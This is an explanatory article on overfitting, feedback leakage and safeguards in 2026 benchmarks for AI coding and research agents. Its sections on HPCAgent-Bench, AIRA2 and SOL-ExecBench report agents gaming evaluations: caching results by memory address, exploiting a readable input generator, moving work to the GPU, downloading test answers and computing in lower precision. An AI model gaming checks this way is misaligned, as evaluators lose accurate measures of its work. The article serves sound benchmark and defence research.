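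The agents with numerical scores show how pessimistic a bound can be. Fifty accuracy scores on 5,000 examples can carry about 614 bits, for which Gallego's formula gives an r of about 21 percentage points. Some of these agents ran for several hundred rounds, which would make r even larger, but their validation and holdout results stayed close on every dataset.

### Reproducing a result from 32 tokens

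Bertran and colleagues also tested how much information a successful strategy contains. Whenever an agent with numerical feedback set a new best score, another agent read its logs and described the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then trained its own model using this description and the training data, without access to the original code or the validation set. The reproduction counted as successful if its validation result was at most 5% worse than the original, in relative terms.

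It succeeded at 38 of the 41 new best scores, which the researchers call checkpoints. The three failures were on two image datasets, and allowing 64 tokens did not change the total. The descriptions were dense lists of settings, such as the type of network, the learning rate and the batch size. One strategy for training a language model had about 30 unusual settings, and its performance held up with a 16-token description but not with an 8-token one.

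On the six datasets where the researchers tried a blank description, the fresh agents performed close to the original agent's first attempt and well below its later ones, so their other results did not come only from what they already knew.

A description of 32 tokens cannot hold the answers to thousands of validation examples, so a successful reproduction suggests that the original strategy did not depend on those answers. The formal guarantee is much weaker. If each token comes from a vocabulary of 100,000, 32 tokens can carry about 530 bits, and the margin with 5,000 examples is about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose, because it counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. The bound also covers only the reproduced model. Neither experiment can account for validation data that Claude might have memorised in training.

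### Using failed reproductions to find overfitting

If a high score depends on details of the validation set, a fresh agent with a short description should not be able to repeat it. To test this, Bertran and colleagues made agents overfit. They let the agents open the validation examples and told them in the prompt that maximising validation accuracy was their only goal. On some datasets, they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. For one image dataset, they cut the validation set from 5,000 examples to 200.

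The agents soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The fresh agents received descriptions of up to 128 tokens, four times the limit in the main test.

| Original result | Reproduction failed | Reproduction succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted by more than 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Not overfitted by more than 10% | 6 | 58 |

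The test flagged every overfitted checkpoint (a sensitivity of 100%) and cleared 58 of the 64 others (a specificity of 91%). Its usefulness depends on how common overfitting is. If 5 of 100 solutions were overfitted and the same rates applied, the test would flag those 5 and about 9 that were not. A failed reproduction is therefore a reason to inspect a solution but doesn't prove overfitting, since the description may have left out something important.

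The perfect sensitivity comes from blatant cases of overfitting. A fresh agent could not train on validation data because it had none, and it had instructions to ignore any advice to use such data. Milder overfitting, from hundreds of small choices that each happened to suit the validation set, may be harder to detect.

### Thousands of examples or three configurations

Gallego relies on nearly the same inequality as Bertran and colleagues but found frequent overfitting, whereas they found almost none in ordinary use. Test size explains part of the difference. In Gallego's formula, r is 0.062B with 50 bits of feedback and 5,000 examples, but 1.33B with 10 bits and three configurations. The Metal agents also received far more than 10 bits.

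What the agents submit also matters. A model trained on other data has no simple way to recognise one of 5,000 hidden examples, and storing all the answers would take thousands of bits, but a kernel can treat a measured configuration differently with a single branch. The machine-learning agents also exploited the validation set when they could open it and were instructed to maximise the score.

The reproduction test would probably work less well for kernels, because a shortcut can be as easy to describe as a good idea. An instruction to handle d = 2 separately with three multiplications fits into 32 tokens. A fresh agent could use it to rebuild Opus's sumcheck kernel, with the same speedup on the measured configurations and the same neglected code for the others. The reproduction would succeed without revealing the overfitting. A better version for kernels would leave the measured values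 out of the description and time the rebuilt program on new configurations.

Limiting a kernel agent to one bit of feedback per round would remove the error messages and timings that help it write fast, correct kernels, and would not hide configurations that the task description already names. A harness could instead give full feedback on a few visible configurations and add one bit per round from a large hidden set. By Gallego's formula, ten rounds would require about 530 hidden configurations for r = 0.1B, or about 130 for r = 0.2B.

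The running time need not rule this out. Gallego's harness launches a kernel about 40 times to measure its speed on one configuration. If each launch takes 10 milliseconds, 530 configurations take about three and a half minutes per round, plus the time to check the outputs. It may be harder to find enough different configurations for settings with few standard values, such as the modulus.

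## Separate secret inputs for feedback and grading in HPCAgent-Bench

A designer can use two hidden sets of inputs instead of rationing the feedback from one. The harness scores the agent's drafts on one set of random inputs and the final program on another, so even frequent feedback reveals nothing about the specific inputs used for the final grade. A team at ETH Zurich built HPCAgent-Bench around this design and released it in October 2026. The team also ran agents without any scores to measure the effect of the feedback.

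The benchmark has 722 kernels. Budanaz and colleagues use "kernel" to mean any small, speed-critical calculation, whether it runs on a GPU or a CPU. Of the 722, 262 are short loops that test how well the agent can restructure code, 179 are scientific calculations from fields such as weather forecasting and molecular dynamics, and 281 are machine-learning operations or models, most of them adapted from KernelBench. The agent has to write a faster version of each kernel in a language such as C, Fortran or Triton.

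### Two secret seeds

The harness, which Budanaz and colleagues call the judge, runs outside the agent's sandbox, so the agent cannot report its own times. The judge creates the inputs with a random-number generator, which always produces the same inputs from the same starting number, or seed. It uses one secret seed for the score tool, which the agent can call while it works, and another for the final grade.

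Each draw picks the kernel's dimensions from a permitted range and fills its arrays with uniform, normal or lognormal random numbers. KernelBench-Verified, by contrast, kept the input sizes fixed. By default, the score tool returns only a speedup. The person running the benchmark can turn on compiler messages, but the tool never shows the program's output.

Gallego's bound shows why the second seed matters. Because the feedback does not come from the graded inputs, the final program counts as a single program chosen before those inputs were drawn, however many speedups the agent has seen. Its score is right on average but can still be imprecise. The formula gives an r of 0.61B for one program and four inputs.

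The benchmark has three modes, which differ in how often the agent may use each set of inputs.

| Mode | Calls to the score tool | Submissions for the final grade |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | One |
| Single-submission | Unlimited | One |
| Open-submission | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Budanaz and colleagues recommend the single-submission mode for comparing agents. They give no explicit reason, but the design suggests that if an agent could submit repeatedly and see each grade, results from the submission seed would enter the optimisation loop and defeat the purpose of the second seed. Blind mode also prevents this, but it removes feedback that made the programs faster in the team's own experiments.

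### When a speedup counts

An answer has to be correct on every graded input. For calculations with long sums, the judge lets the allowed error grow with the square root of the number of terms, because independent rounding errors partly cancel out. The released version also checks the output as a whole:

‖x − x_ref‖ ≤ r·‖x_ref‖

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and r is a small constant. A program that writes only zeros fails this check however small the correct entries are, because its error is as large as the correct output. The check would therefore catch the all-zero softmax output that passes in KernelBench. Budanaz and colleagues tested their tolerances on 17 kinds of deliberately corrupted output. On the scientific kernels, up to 7.0% of the wrong results passed without the new check and up to 3.2% passed with it.

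The judge measures speed by running the baseline and the answer several times on each of several inputs. Most published results use four inputs and five timed runs. The speedup on each input is the ratio of the median times, but it counts only if a Mann–Whitney test supports it. This test uses only the order of the running times, so one unusually slow run has little effect.

With five runs each, the test compares every time for the answer with every time for the baseline, for a total of 25 pairs. If the two programs were equally fast, there would be 252 equally likely ways to rank the answer's five times among the ten. The answer is faster in at least 20 pairs in 19 of these rankings (7.5%), and in at least 19 pairs in 28 of them (11%). The benchmark requires a probability below 10%, so the answer must be faster in at least 20 pairs.

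If the test does not confirm a difference, the judge records a speedup of 1. A confirmed slowdown counts as a speedup below 1. The threshold is lenient. A program exactly as fast as the baseline would still get a false speedup on about 7.5% of inputs, but that speedup would be no larger than the timing noise. Recording unconfirmed differences as 1 changed only 215 of 8,764 correct timings (2.5%).

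### What the safeguards caught

Budanaz and colleagues relaxed some of the safeguards to see whether agents would exploit the change. With fixed inputs, Qwen3.8-27B achieved a speedup of 5,309× on a task that sums an array. Its program stored the sum and returned it whenever the array had the same memory address and the same numbers at a few sampled positions. On new inputs, where it had to do the addition, the program's speedup was 20×. The judge normally switches between several inputs while timing a program, so a stored result is wrong on the next run and the answer fails.

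Other checks look for speedups that the hardware could not deliver and for suspicious code, such as code that reads files or loads other programs. These checks flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions for manual inspection. For example, two programs in the CPU tests had moved their calculation to the GPU. New inputs would not have exposed them, because their results were correct. One agent tried to infer hidden parameters from the reported speedups, but it gained nothing because the final grade used different inputs.

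The most instructive failures came from a task that asks for the first number in an array above a threshold. Agents could read an input generator that always placed the only such number between 40% and 70% of the way through the array, although the task does not require this. Twelve of 36 final answers searched that stretch first, and the whole array only if they found nothing there. Qwen3.8-27B wrote seven of these twelve, Kimi-K2.7 five and OSS-120B none.

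These answers are correct on every input that the readable generator can produce. A second secret seed for the same generator would not have exposed them, because it hides the numbers but not the pattern they follow. The judge has its own generator, which the agents cannot read. It adds an earlier match to every array, so the twelve programs return the wrong position and fail. The agents did not need the shortcut to make the search fast. In single-submission runs that used the judge's generator, all seven answers to this task were correct, with speedups between 2.6 and 56.

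The team also found weak inputs in kernels taken from other benchmarks, and repaired the inputs for 201 kernels. On 18 of the adopted tasks, a program that ignored its input had passed the correctness check. On 14 KernelBench problems, such a program still passes the four-part check in KernelBench-Verified.

To test whether the gains depended on one machine, Budanaz and colleagues ran the answers for the short loops on a second machine with different processors and GPUs. They left out programs with device-specific code, which made up 29% of the C answers and 25% of the HIP answers. Of the remaining programs, 583 of 592 for CPUs and 493 of 512 for GPUs were still correct. The kernels with the largest speedups were mostly the same on both machines.

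### The cost of working without scores

The blind runs show what agents lose without the score tool. The table gives the combined results for up to three models, with 95% confidence intervals for speed. "Billed tokens" are the pieces of text the model reads and writes. Text it has already processed in an earlier turn counts for a tenth as much.

| Comparison | Speed of blind runs relative to the others | Change in kernels solved | Reduction in billed tokens |
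|---|---|---|---|
| Blind and open, 40 short loops | 0.88 (0.81–0.97) | −6.2 points | 1.69 times |
| Blind and single, 40 short loops | 0.86 (0.78–0.95) | −5.6 points | 1.42 times |
| Blind and single, 40 scientific kernels | 0.81 (0.69–0.94) | −8.3 points | 1.78 times |

Blind and single-submission runs differ only in whether the agent has the score tool, so the last two rows isolate its effect. Extra submissions made no such difference. In two comparisons, the speed ratios between single and open submission were 0.98 and 0.97, and the data ruled out a difference as large as 1.2 times. An agent with a score tool therefore gains little from repeated access to the final grade.

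The speed figures slightly understate the loss because they include only kernels that the agent solved in both modes. The average in the first row also combines two models with very different results. Without scores, Kimi-K2.7 reached 0.83 times its usual speed and used 2.65 times fewer billed tokens. OSS-120B reached 0.94 times its usual speed and saved hardly any tokens, and neither change was statistically significant.

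### Variation between identical runs

The same agent can produce very different programs for the same task. Budanaz and colleagues ran two models 20 times each on four kernels. On a text-search kernel, Qwen3.8-27B's speedups ranged from 0.51 to almost 100, depending mainly on the algorithm it chose. The five runs that used the textbook method had a median speedup of 0.90, and the four that used lookup tables and several processor cores had a median of 79. With most of the randomness removed from the model's choices, speedups still ranged from 1.8 to 11.

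This variation limits what a comparison can detect. With one run per kernel in each of two modes, the smallest speed ratio that the test would find 80% of the time is

exp(2.8 · √2 · σ / √n)

where n is the number of kernels and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the speedup between identical runs. The factor 2.8 comes from the 80% target and a significance level of 5%, and √2 is there because both modes vary. With 40 kernels, the detectable ratio is 1.3 for OSS-120B (σ = 0.41) and 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B (σ = 1.09). Detecting a difference of 10% would take about 290 kernels for OSS-120B and about 2,050 for Qwen3.8-27B, nearly three times as many as the benchmark contains.

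The comparisons of blind and open runs could detect only ratios of about 1.2 or more for each model, which suggests that the four kernels in this study varied more than usual. Kimi-K2.7's loss is almost exactly that large. An effect so close to the limit is easy to miss, and estimates that reach significance tend to be somewhat too high. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, since agents lost speed on both the short loops and the scientific kernels.

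The comparisons also cover only three models, all with downloadable weights, and no more than 40 kernels each. The team tested none of the strongest proprietary models and did not test blind mode on the machine-learning kernels. A stronger model might lose less without scores because it makes better initial choices, or lose more because it uses feedback better.

### Lost capability or lost overfitting

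Blind runs are more likely to be slower because agents write worse programs without feedback than because agents with feedback overfit to the score tool's inputs. The final grade uses fresh inputs, so a program that was fast only on the score tool's inputs would lose its advantage there, and any lead that remains reflects a better program. The KernelBench feedback experiment with DeepSeek-R1 could not distinguish these explanations because it had no separate final tests.

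Some overfitting could remain after the seed changes. Both sets of inputs follow the same rules, so a program tuned for common sizes at the expense of rare ones would do well on both.

The experiment does not show how much the agents with scores overfitted, because Budanaz and colleagues do not report each program's speedup on both sets of inputs. Those speedups would not have been directly comparable anyway. In the experiments, the score tool reported the fastest of five runs on one input, while the final grade used median times on several inputs, so the final speedup could be lower without any overfitting.

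Less effort may explain part of the loss. Blind agents had the same token limits but used fewer tokens, perhaps because they stopped once their programs seemed good enough. To separate the effect of missing information from that of stopping early, researchers could make blind agents keep working until they have used as many tokens as the others. They could also test whether one-bit feedback, which was enough for Bertran and colleagues' machine-learning agents, is enough for these kernels.

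### Public tests in Accelerate Bench

Other benchmarks released in 2026 give the agent different information. Accelerate Bench, from November, reports details of each test run but later adds private inputs. The check in *BACKENDFORGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) reveals very little but uses the tests that decide the grade.

| Benchmark | What the agent learns while it works | What decides the final grade |
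|---|---|---|
| HPCAgent-Bench, single-submission | A speedup on secret inputs | New secret inputs |
| Accelerate Bench | Correctness, running time and any failing step, on public inputs | Private inputs, in most tasks together with the public ones |
| BackendForge with self-check | Pass or fail, and roughly where it failed | The same hidden tests |

Liu and colleagues score each program in Accelerate Bench by the share of the baseline's running time it saves, so a correct program that runs twice as fast scores 50%. Incorrect programs score zero. Across the 32 tasks, the 16 agents' average scores ranged from 25.5% to 67.4%. Agents rarely lost points for incorrect programs, since 472 of the 512 they submitted passed the private checks.

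An agent gains less from tuning to the public inputs when they account for less of the total running time. Suppose a task adds up the running times of two public inputs, which take one minute each, and two private inputs, which take three minutes each. Doubling a program's speed on only the public inputs cuts the total from eight minutes to seven, a 12.5% reduction, whereas doubling it on all four cuts the total by 50%. Larger private inputs therefore reduce the benefit of overfitting but do not remove it.

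The agent also has to decide which of its versions to submit, and its public timings are an unreliable guide. Liu and colleagues examined seven runs on a task that involves solving large systems of equations. In six, the agent submitted a version other than the one with the best public time. The researchers retimed both versions in three rounds of private tests. The submitted version was faster in every round for two runs and slower in every round for two others, and the order changed between rounds in the remaining two. Most versions had only one public timing, so the best public time was often due to luck.

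Random private inputs also add some noise to the scores. Liu and colleagues regraded 173 finished, unchanged programs from two agents twice. Ten programs passed once and failed once. Three had failed to run, and the other seven had numerical errors that fell on either side of the allowed limit. Many tasks draw new private inputs for every grading, so a program close to the limit can pass on one draw and fail on the next. The overall score of the agent GPT-6 Astra had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across repeated gradings, compared with 2.5 points across independent runs.

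Every agent in Accelerate Bench had the public test, so the benchmark cannot show how much the feedback helped. Liu and colleagues found that runs in which the agent timed programs but did not profile them scored 14 points higher on average than runs in which they found neither kind of command. After they adjusted for the task and the model, the difference fell to 4.4 points (95% interval −4.0 to 12.8). The higher scores came largely from the tasks and models for which timing was common. HPCAgent-Bench avoids this problem by running the same models on the same kernels with and without the score tool.

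### A pass-or-fail check in BackendForge

BackendForge tests correctness rather than speed. In each of its 56 tasks, the agent builds a backend service, the part of a web application that stores data and answers requests, from a written specification and a formal list of the requests it must handle. After the agent finishes, the harness sends requests to the service and checks the replies. The benchmark has 7,890 hidden tests, about 141 per task, and a service must pass all the tests for its task.

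Guo and colleagues started with 7,250 tests and added 640 that exposed mistakes in their own reference services. They accepted a test only if the specification supported it, so the extra tests did not introduce secret requirements. With the added tests, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 55.4% to 28.6%. Many of them checked access rights or whether the service kept its data consistent, which an agent can easily overlook when it tests its own work.

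In the main experiment, the agents received no results from the hidden tests. Guo and colleagues then gave one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a self-check that ran the full hidden set during development. It reported only whether the service passed and, if not, whether it had failed during building, startup or testing. The model solved 2 of the 56 tasks without the self-check and 7 with it, including the original 2. If the self-check made no difference, all five changes would go in the same direction about 6% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not strong.

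The model still failed 49 tasks. A failure in the testing phase could mean that anywhere from one to all 141 tests had failed, and the agent had to find the mistake itself. In one task, the self-check failed nine times, and the model then submitted the service although it could have continued.

Each call to the self-check has four possible replies, so it gives the agent at most two bits of information, far less than a speedup from HPCAgent-Bench's score tool. But this information comes from the final tests, so it is optimisation-loop leakage. The agent can keep trying until it passes the exact tests that decide the grade, and a service that passes on the ninth attempt may still contain mistakes that those tests miss. An agent that cannot see the tests can do little to tailor its code to them, so most of the five new successes are probably real improvements, but Guo and colleagues had no third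 set of tests to confirm this.

They could have used some of the hidden tests for the self-check and kept the rest for the grade, much as AIRA2 uses separate hidden data for search and selection. The self-check would then be less reliable for the agent, because a service has to pass every test, and one that passed the self-check could still fail the task over a single rule that only the final tests covered.

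## Separate hidden data for search and selection in AIRA2

Using a hidden test to pick the winner from many candidates inflates the winner's score, even if the agent never sees a result. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that Meta presented in March. The agent uses one hidden dataset to guide the search, a second to choose the submission and a third to grade it. The researchers also used this arrangement to investigate why earlier agents got worse when they searched for longer.

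### Agents in Kaggle competitions

The agents work on *MLE-bench*, a benchmark that Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built at OpenAI from 75 past Kaggle competitions. *ScienceFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for machine-learning engineering agents. In each competition, the agent gets a task description and labelled data (examples with their correct answers). It has 24 hours to write code that trains a model, and then submits the model's predictions for test examples whose answers it does not have. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret, so Chan and colleagues usually made a new test set from 10% of the public training data. They award bronze, silver and gold medals by comparing the agent's score with the competition's private leaderboard.

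During a run, the agent can check whether its submission is in a valid format, but the checker gives no score. The agent therefore has to test its models on part of the labelled data, called validation data. Five-fold cross-validation, a common method, splits the data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The search then favours the programs with the best validation scores.

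An earlier Meta study, *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), found that these scores became misleading in long searches. Over 24 hours, the validation results of an agent called AIDE kept improving, while its test results levelled off and then dipped slightly. In 90-hour runs on 22 of the simpler competitions, one of the team's own agents peaked at medals in about 53% of attempts and then declined. Another began to decline after about 50 hours.

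Toledo and colleagues attributed the declines to overfitting. They calculated that choosing each final program by its test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. That figure somewhat overstates the avoidable loss, because choosing by test score also favours programs that did well on the test set by luck. Chan and colleagues had also seen medal counts sometimes fall in 100-hour runs, but they attributed this to AIDE's imperfect selection of its best attempt.

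### Hidden Consistent Evaluation

Meta's remedy, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, works as follows:

1. Before the search, the team randomly divides each competition's labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for search and 10% for selection. The division stays the same for every candidate and every run.
2. The agents receive the training data with its labels, write code and train models.
3. A separate program, the orchestrator, runs each finished candidate in its own environment and scores it on the search data. The agents see the score but not the labels, and they never score themselves.
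4. The orchestrator uses the search scores to decide which candidates to develop further.
5. When the time is up, it submits the candidate with the best score on the selection data.
6. The candidate's predictions for the competition's test set decide the result.

Eight agents work in parallel, each with its own GPU. Whenever one finishes, the orchestrator gives it an earlier candidate to improve, or sometimes two to combine. It picks the candidate ranked r out of N with probability proportional to (N − r + 1)⁵. With ten candidates, it picks the top-ranked one 45% of the time and the second 27%, so a false score at the top would misdirect almost half of the new work.

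The search score gives numerical feedback on the programs, so information about the search data can gradually leak into them. The selection data gives no feedback until the search has ended, and the test data is not used to choose anything.

The protocol leaves the agents only 80% of the labelled examples for training, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not retrain the winning program on the rest. Someone also has to prepare the splits for each competition.

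### Removing the protocol

To measure the protocol's effect, the team ran AIRA2 with and without it on 30 competitions, with three runs planned for each. Both versions used Gemini 3.0 Pro. Without the protocol, the agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores. The main measure is the percentile rank, 100 × (N − R)/(N − 1), where R is the agent's place among N leaderboard entries. It ranges from 0 for last place to 100 for first.

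| Average percentile rank | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without the protocol | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives smaller differences, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. It refers to a graph for these figures and does not explain the discrepancy. The number of runs may be the reason. The medal rates for the full system fit 90 runs, as expected, but those for the version without the protocol fit 101. For example, 29.7% is 30 out of 101, and no whole number out of 90 gives that rate. If some competitions had more runs than others, an average over runs would differ from an average over competitions.

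The effect is large on either basis. Assuming the two sets of runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference at 72 hours is about 9 to 30 points, based on the standard errors in the table.

Most of the difference between the versions with and without the protocol had appeared by three hours, so preventing a slow decline can't be the protocol's main benefit. The version without it hardly declined. Between 24 and 72 hours, its percentile rank fell by 0.5 points, with a standard error of more than 4 points on each rank, and its medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. These figures show stagnation, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe its performance as peaking early and then degrading.

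Stagnation can also have causes unrelated to the evaluation. Another version of AIRA2 kept the protocol but started every candidate from scratch instead of building on earlier ones. It gained only 1.2 points over the same 48 hours.

### Noise or memorisation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that inconsistent, noisy scores caused the earlier declines, and that the agents had not memorised their validation data. Their main evidence is that the full system's test performance kept rising over time when the final program was chosen by its search score. Overfitting to the search data should have made those results worse. Choosing by the selection data made only a marginal difference. Choosing by the test scores themselves would have added about 4 points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72 hours.

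Changing validation splits can make progress look better than it is. If an agent scores a model with a true accuracy of 80% on 1,000 randomly chosen examples, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points. If it scores 100 equally good models on 100 different splits, the best score will be about 3.2 points too high on average, by the same calculation as for noisy kernel timings. The best validation score would rise during the search while the test score stayed flat.

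A fixed split makes comparisons more reliable because the models are tested on the same easy and hard examples. The difference between two of these models' scores has a standard error of 1.8 points when they are tested on separate splits. On the same split, the standard error is 1.0 point if one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the examples.

Test performance falls only when worse programs displace better ones, which scoring bugs can cause. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, one agent stored the outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function returned an error of zero, a perfect score, for any predictions. A search that relied on this score would keep the program at the top indefinitely.

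If one candidate in 200 has such a bug, a search has a 22% chance of producing at least one such candidate in 50 and a 92% chance in 500. Longer searches would then give worse test results on average, even though no program had memorised anything.

These mechanisms make the explanation plausible, but the experiment does not isolate them, because the protocol fixes the splits, hides the labels and moves the scoring outside the agent at once. Hiding the labels may itself have prevented memorisation, so the absence of overfitting in the new system is weak evidence about older agents, which could see their validation labels. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, agents that could open the validation set and were told to maximise their score soon trained on it. Testing a version of AIRA2 with fixed splits and external scoring but visible labels would show how much hiding the labels matters.

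Setting aside another 10% of the examples for selection can account for very little of the 19.7 points, since choosing by the search data worked almost as well. A separate selection set may become more valuable in longer searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent that waits for each experiment to finish tests about 1 to 20 candidates a day on demanding tasks. At that rate, eight agents would test 24 to 480 candidates in 72 hours. The researchers accept that true overfitting may appear when agents have more computing power.

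Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "overfitting". Toledo and colleagues used the word for the gap between validation and test results, which they attributed to the limited number of validation examples. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use it to mean memorising data. A program that wins because one split happened to suit it is overfitted only in the first sense.

### Answers that remain within reach

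Hiding labels does not help if the answers are available elsewhere. The code repository for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* lists several competitions whose public files contain or reveal test answers, including three of the 30 in Meta's experiment. In one of these three, which involves locating a smartphone from satellite signals, a log file makes a perfect score trivial. When the team ran AIRA2 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of three runs on this task had a percentile rank of 100 after 24 hours, while the other two were near 5. A leak could explain this pattern, but the scores alone are not proof of one.

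AIRA2 did exploit public answers on a second benchmark, AIRS-Bench, which has 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research. The agent beat the best published result on 11 tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then read the code and found problems in five of the 11, such as training on test data. On a task with questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset and built a table of the test answers, which gave it a perfect score.

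### Replaying reference patches

Noise causes similar confusion in benchmarks of code speed. In GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, agents try to make existing software projects faster. Each task comes with a reference patch, a code change known to make the project faster. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, timed all 740 reference patches again on four types of Google Cloud machine, with three rounds on each, and checked whether each patch still met the rule originally used to accept its task into the benchmark.

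| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original code in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's rule in all 12 replays | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

The low counts for GSO and SWE-Perf have different causes. Most GSO patches were faster than the original code every time, but many of these fell at least once below the 1.2 speedup that GSO generally requires on every selected test.

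SWE-Perf's patches had almost no measurable effect, with a gain of only 0.03%. Its timings were the steadiest of the three, with a median standard deviation of 1.41 percentage points across the replays, compared with 3.81 for GSO, but even that variation easily hides so small a gain. The 0.03% is a cautious estimate, since SWE-Perf counts only as much of a gain as its statistical test supports. Chen, Sun and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's tests, which come from the projects' ordinary unit tests, put too little load on the code that the patches improve.

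Requiring success in all 12 replays is also strict. A patch with a 95% chance of meeting its rule in each independent replay would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their count may leave out usable tasks.

An agent's patch could similarly look 6% faster during the search and no faster in the final evaluation because of a lucky timing measurement, or because the gain was real but only on one type of processor. A reader might mistake either for overfitting to the visible tests.

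### Separating the causes

Repeating the measurement before changing the tests can separate noise from overfitting. The total drop has two parts:

search score − fresh score = (search score − repeat score) + (repeat score − fresh score)

The repeat score is the average of several new runs on the original tests, and the fresh score is the average of several runs on new tests. Suppose a kernel has a speedup of 1.40 during the search, 1.31 when repeated and 1.08 on new inputs. Lucky timing accounts for 0.09 of the 0.32 drop, and the change of inputs accounts for the other 0.23. A drop caused by new inputs is not always overfitting, because the new inputs may leave less room for improvement, as they did for two of Gallego's kernels.

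Some errors survive repetition and need a different check.

| Cause of a high score | Result of repeating the same test | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky timing or training run | The score usually falls | More runs |
| Program tuned to the tests | The score stays high | New tests |
| Bug in the scoring code | The score stays high | An independent scorer on the same data |
| Gain that depends on the hardware | The score stays high on that machine | Another type of machine |

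In machine learning, how the drop divides into its two parts also depends on what the researcher repeats. If the researcher retrains a model but scores it on the same validation examples, any luck in the choice of examples affects every score, so it counts as overfitting, the second part of the drop. Drawing a new split each time makes that luck count as noise, the first part.

Meta could apply these checks to the programs that won under self-reported scores. Rescoring them on the original splits with an external scorer would expose bugs, and retraining them with new random seeds on the training portion alone would expose lucky runs and any use of validation labels in training. If the validation scores were still higher than the test scores, the likely cause would be the choice of validation examples.

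## Kernel search without official scores on SOL-ExecBench

AIRA2's agents saw scores from one hidden dataset while they worked. In a kernel search that Amazon presented in November 2026, the agents received no scores from the official evaluation. Their only feedback came from tests and timings on Amazon's own machines, while people watched the public leaderboard and decided what to submit.

The leaderboard belongs to a benchmark that NVIDIA released in March 2026 for its B200 chip. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) takes its 235 problems from 124 AI models: 94 single operations (L1), 82 chains of operations (L2), 33 low-precision calculations (Quantization) and 26 kernels from an earlier benchmark, FlashInfer-Bench. Most problems have 16 configurations, and *SOLAR* (2026) reports a total of 3,957.

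### A score tied to the hardware limit

"SOL" stands for speed of light, an engineering term for the shortest time the hardware allows. NVIDIA's SOLAR tool counts the arithmetic operations and the bytes that a calculation needs, divides each by the chip's maximum rate, and takes the longer of the two times. The score compares a kernel with this limit and with a baseline, a PyTorch program that NVIDIA's own agents optimised:

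S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

T_b is the baseline's time, T_SOL is the limit and T_k is the kernel's time. If the baseline takes 10 ms, the limit is 2 ms and the kernel takes 4 ms, the score is 8/(2 + 8) = 0.8. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the limit scores 1, and an incorrect one scores 0.

The same time saving adds more to the score when the kernel is closer to the limit. In the same example, cutting the time from 10 ms to 7 ms adds 0.12, while cutting it from 5 ms to 2 ms adds 0.27. Each board ranks teams by their average score. No score can exceed 1, so a single false 1,000x speedup cannot dominate the average.

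If a kernel runs faster than the limit, the organisers look for an error or a cheat. This can raise false alarms, because SOLAR's limit depends on the inputs' sizes but not their values. A kernel that makes legitimate use of repeated or structured data could therefore beat the limit.

The harness also runs each submission in a separate process, gives it fresh inputs, and checks for work hidden from the timer and for tampering with the timer. A language model reviews the code. In the runs that produced the baselines, these safeguards rejected 589 of the agents' submissions (14.5%) for reward hacking. The most common offence, with 259 cases, was computing in a lower precision than the problem required. The true rate could be higher, since Lin and colleagues could count only the cases they detected.

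None of these safeguards hides the test configurations. Anyone who downloads NVIDIA's *SOL ExecBench* software gets the input sizes, the error tolerances and a harness to run locally. NVIDIA keeps the baseline programs secret but publishes their running times. It also held back ten extra problems for a competition, but the 235 public problems have no held-out configurations.

### Amazon's search

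*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts its search on each problem from a PyTorch program, the input sizes and the number formats, without an example kernel. A child agent receives one direction to try and sometimes an earlier kernel. It writes a new kernel, compiles it and times it on a B200, normally stopping at its first correct one. Every correct kernel goes into the problem's archive. A controller agent reads the archive, chooses which kernel to build on and writes directions for the next child agents. All the agents use Claude Opus 5.5, and more than a thousand sessions ran at once.

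The archive keeps slow kernels because they can lead to fast ones. On one Quantization problem, a kernel had a speedup of 9.71 when the controller requested a complete rewrite of one part of it. The first attempt had a speedup of only 1.52, but two steps later the new design reached 13.97.

For most of the run, the reward was the geometric mean of the speedups over NVIDIA's published baseline times, with the new kernel timed on Amazon's GPUs. Late in the run, the system ranked kernels with NVIDIA's score formula instead, still using its own timings. Neither the child agents nor the controller ever received official scores, ranks or submission results.

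On 11 November 2026, Amazon was first on all three boards it had entered.

| Board | Problems | Official score | Average of the best local scores | Official speedup over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 94 | 0.823 | 0.893 | 4.04 |
| L2 | 82 | 0.819 | 0.899 | 3.62 |
| Quantization | 33 | 0.910 | 0.938 | 9.19 |

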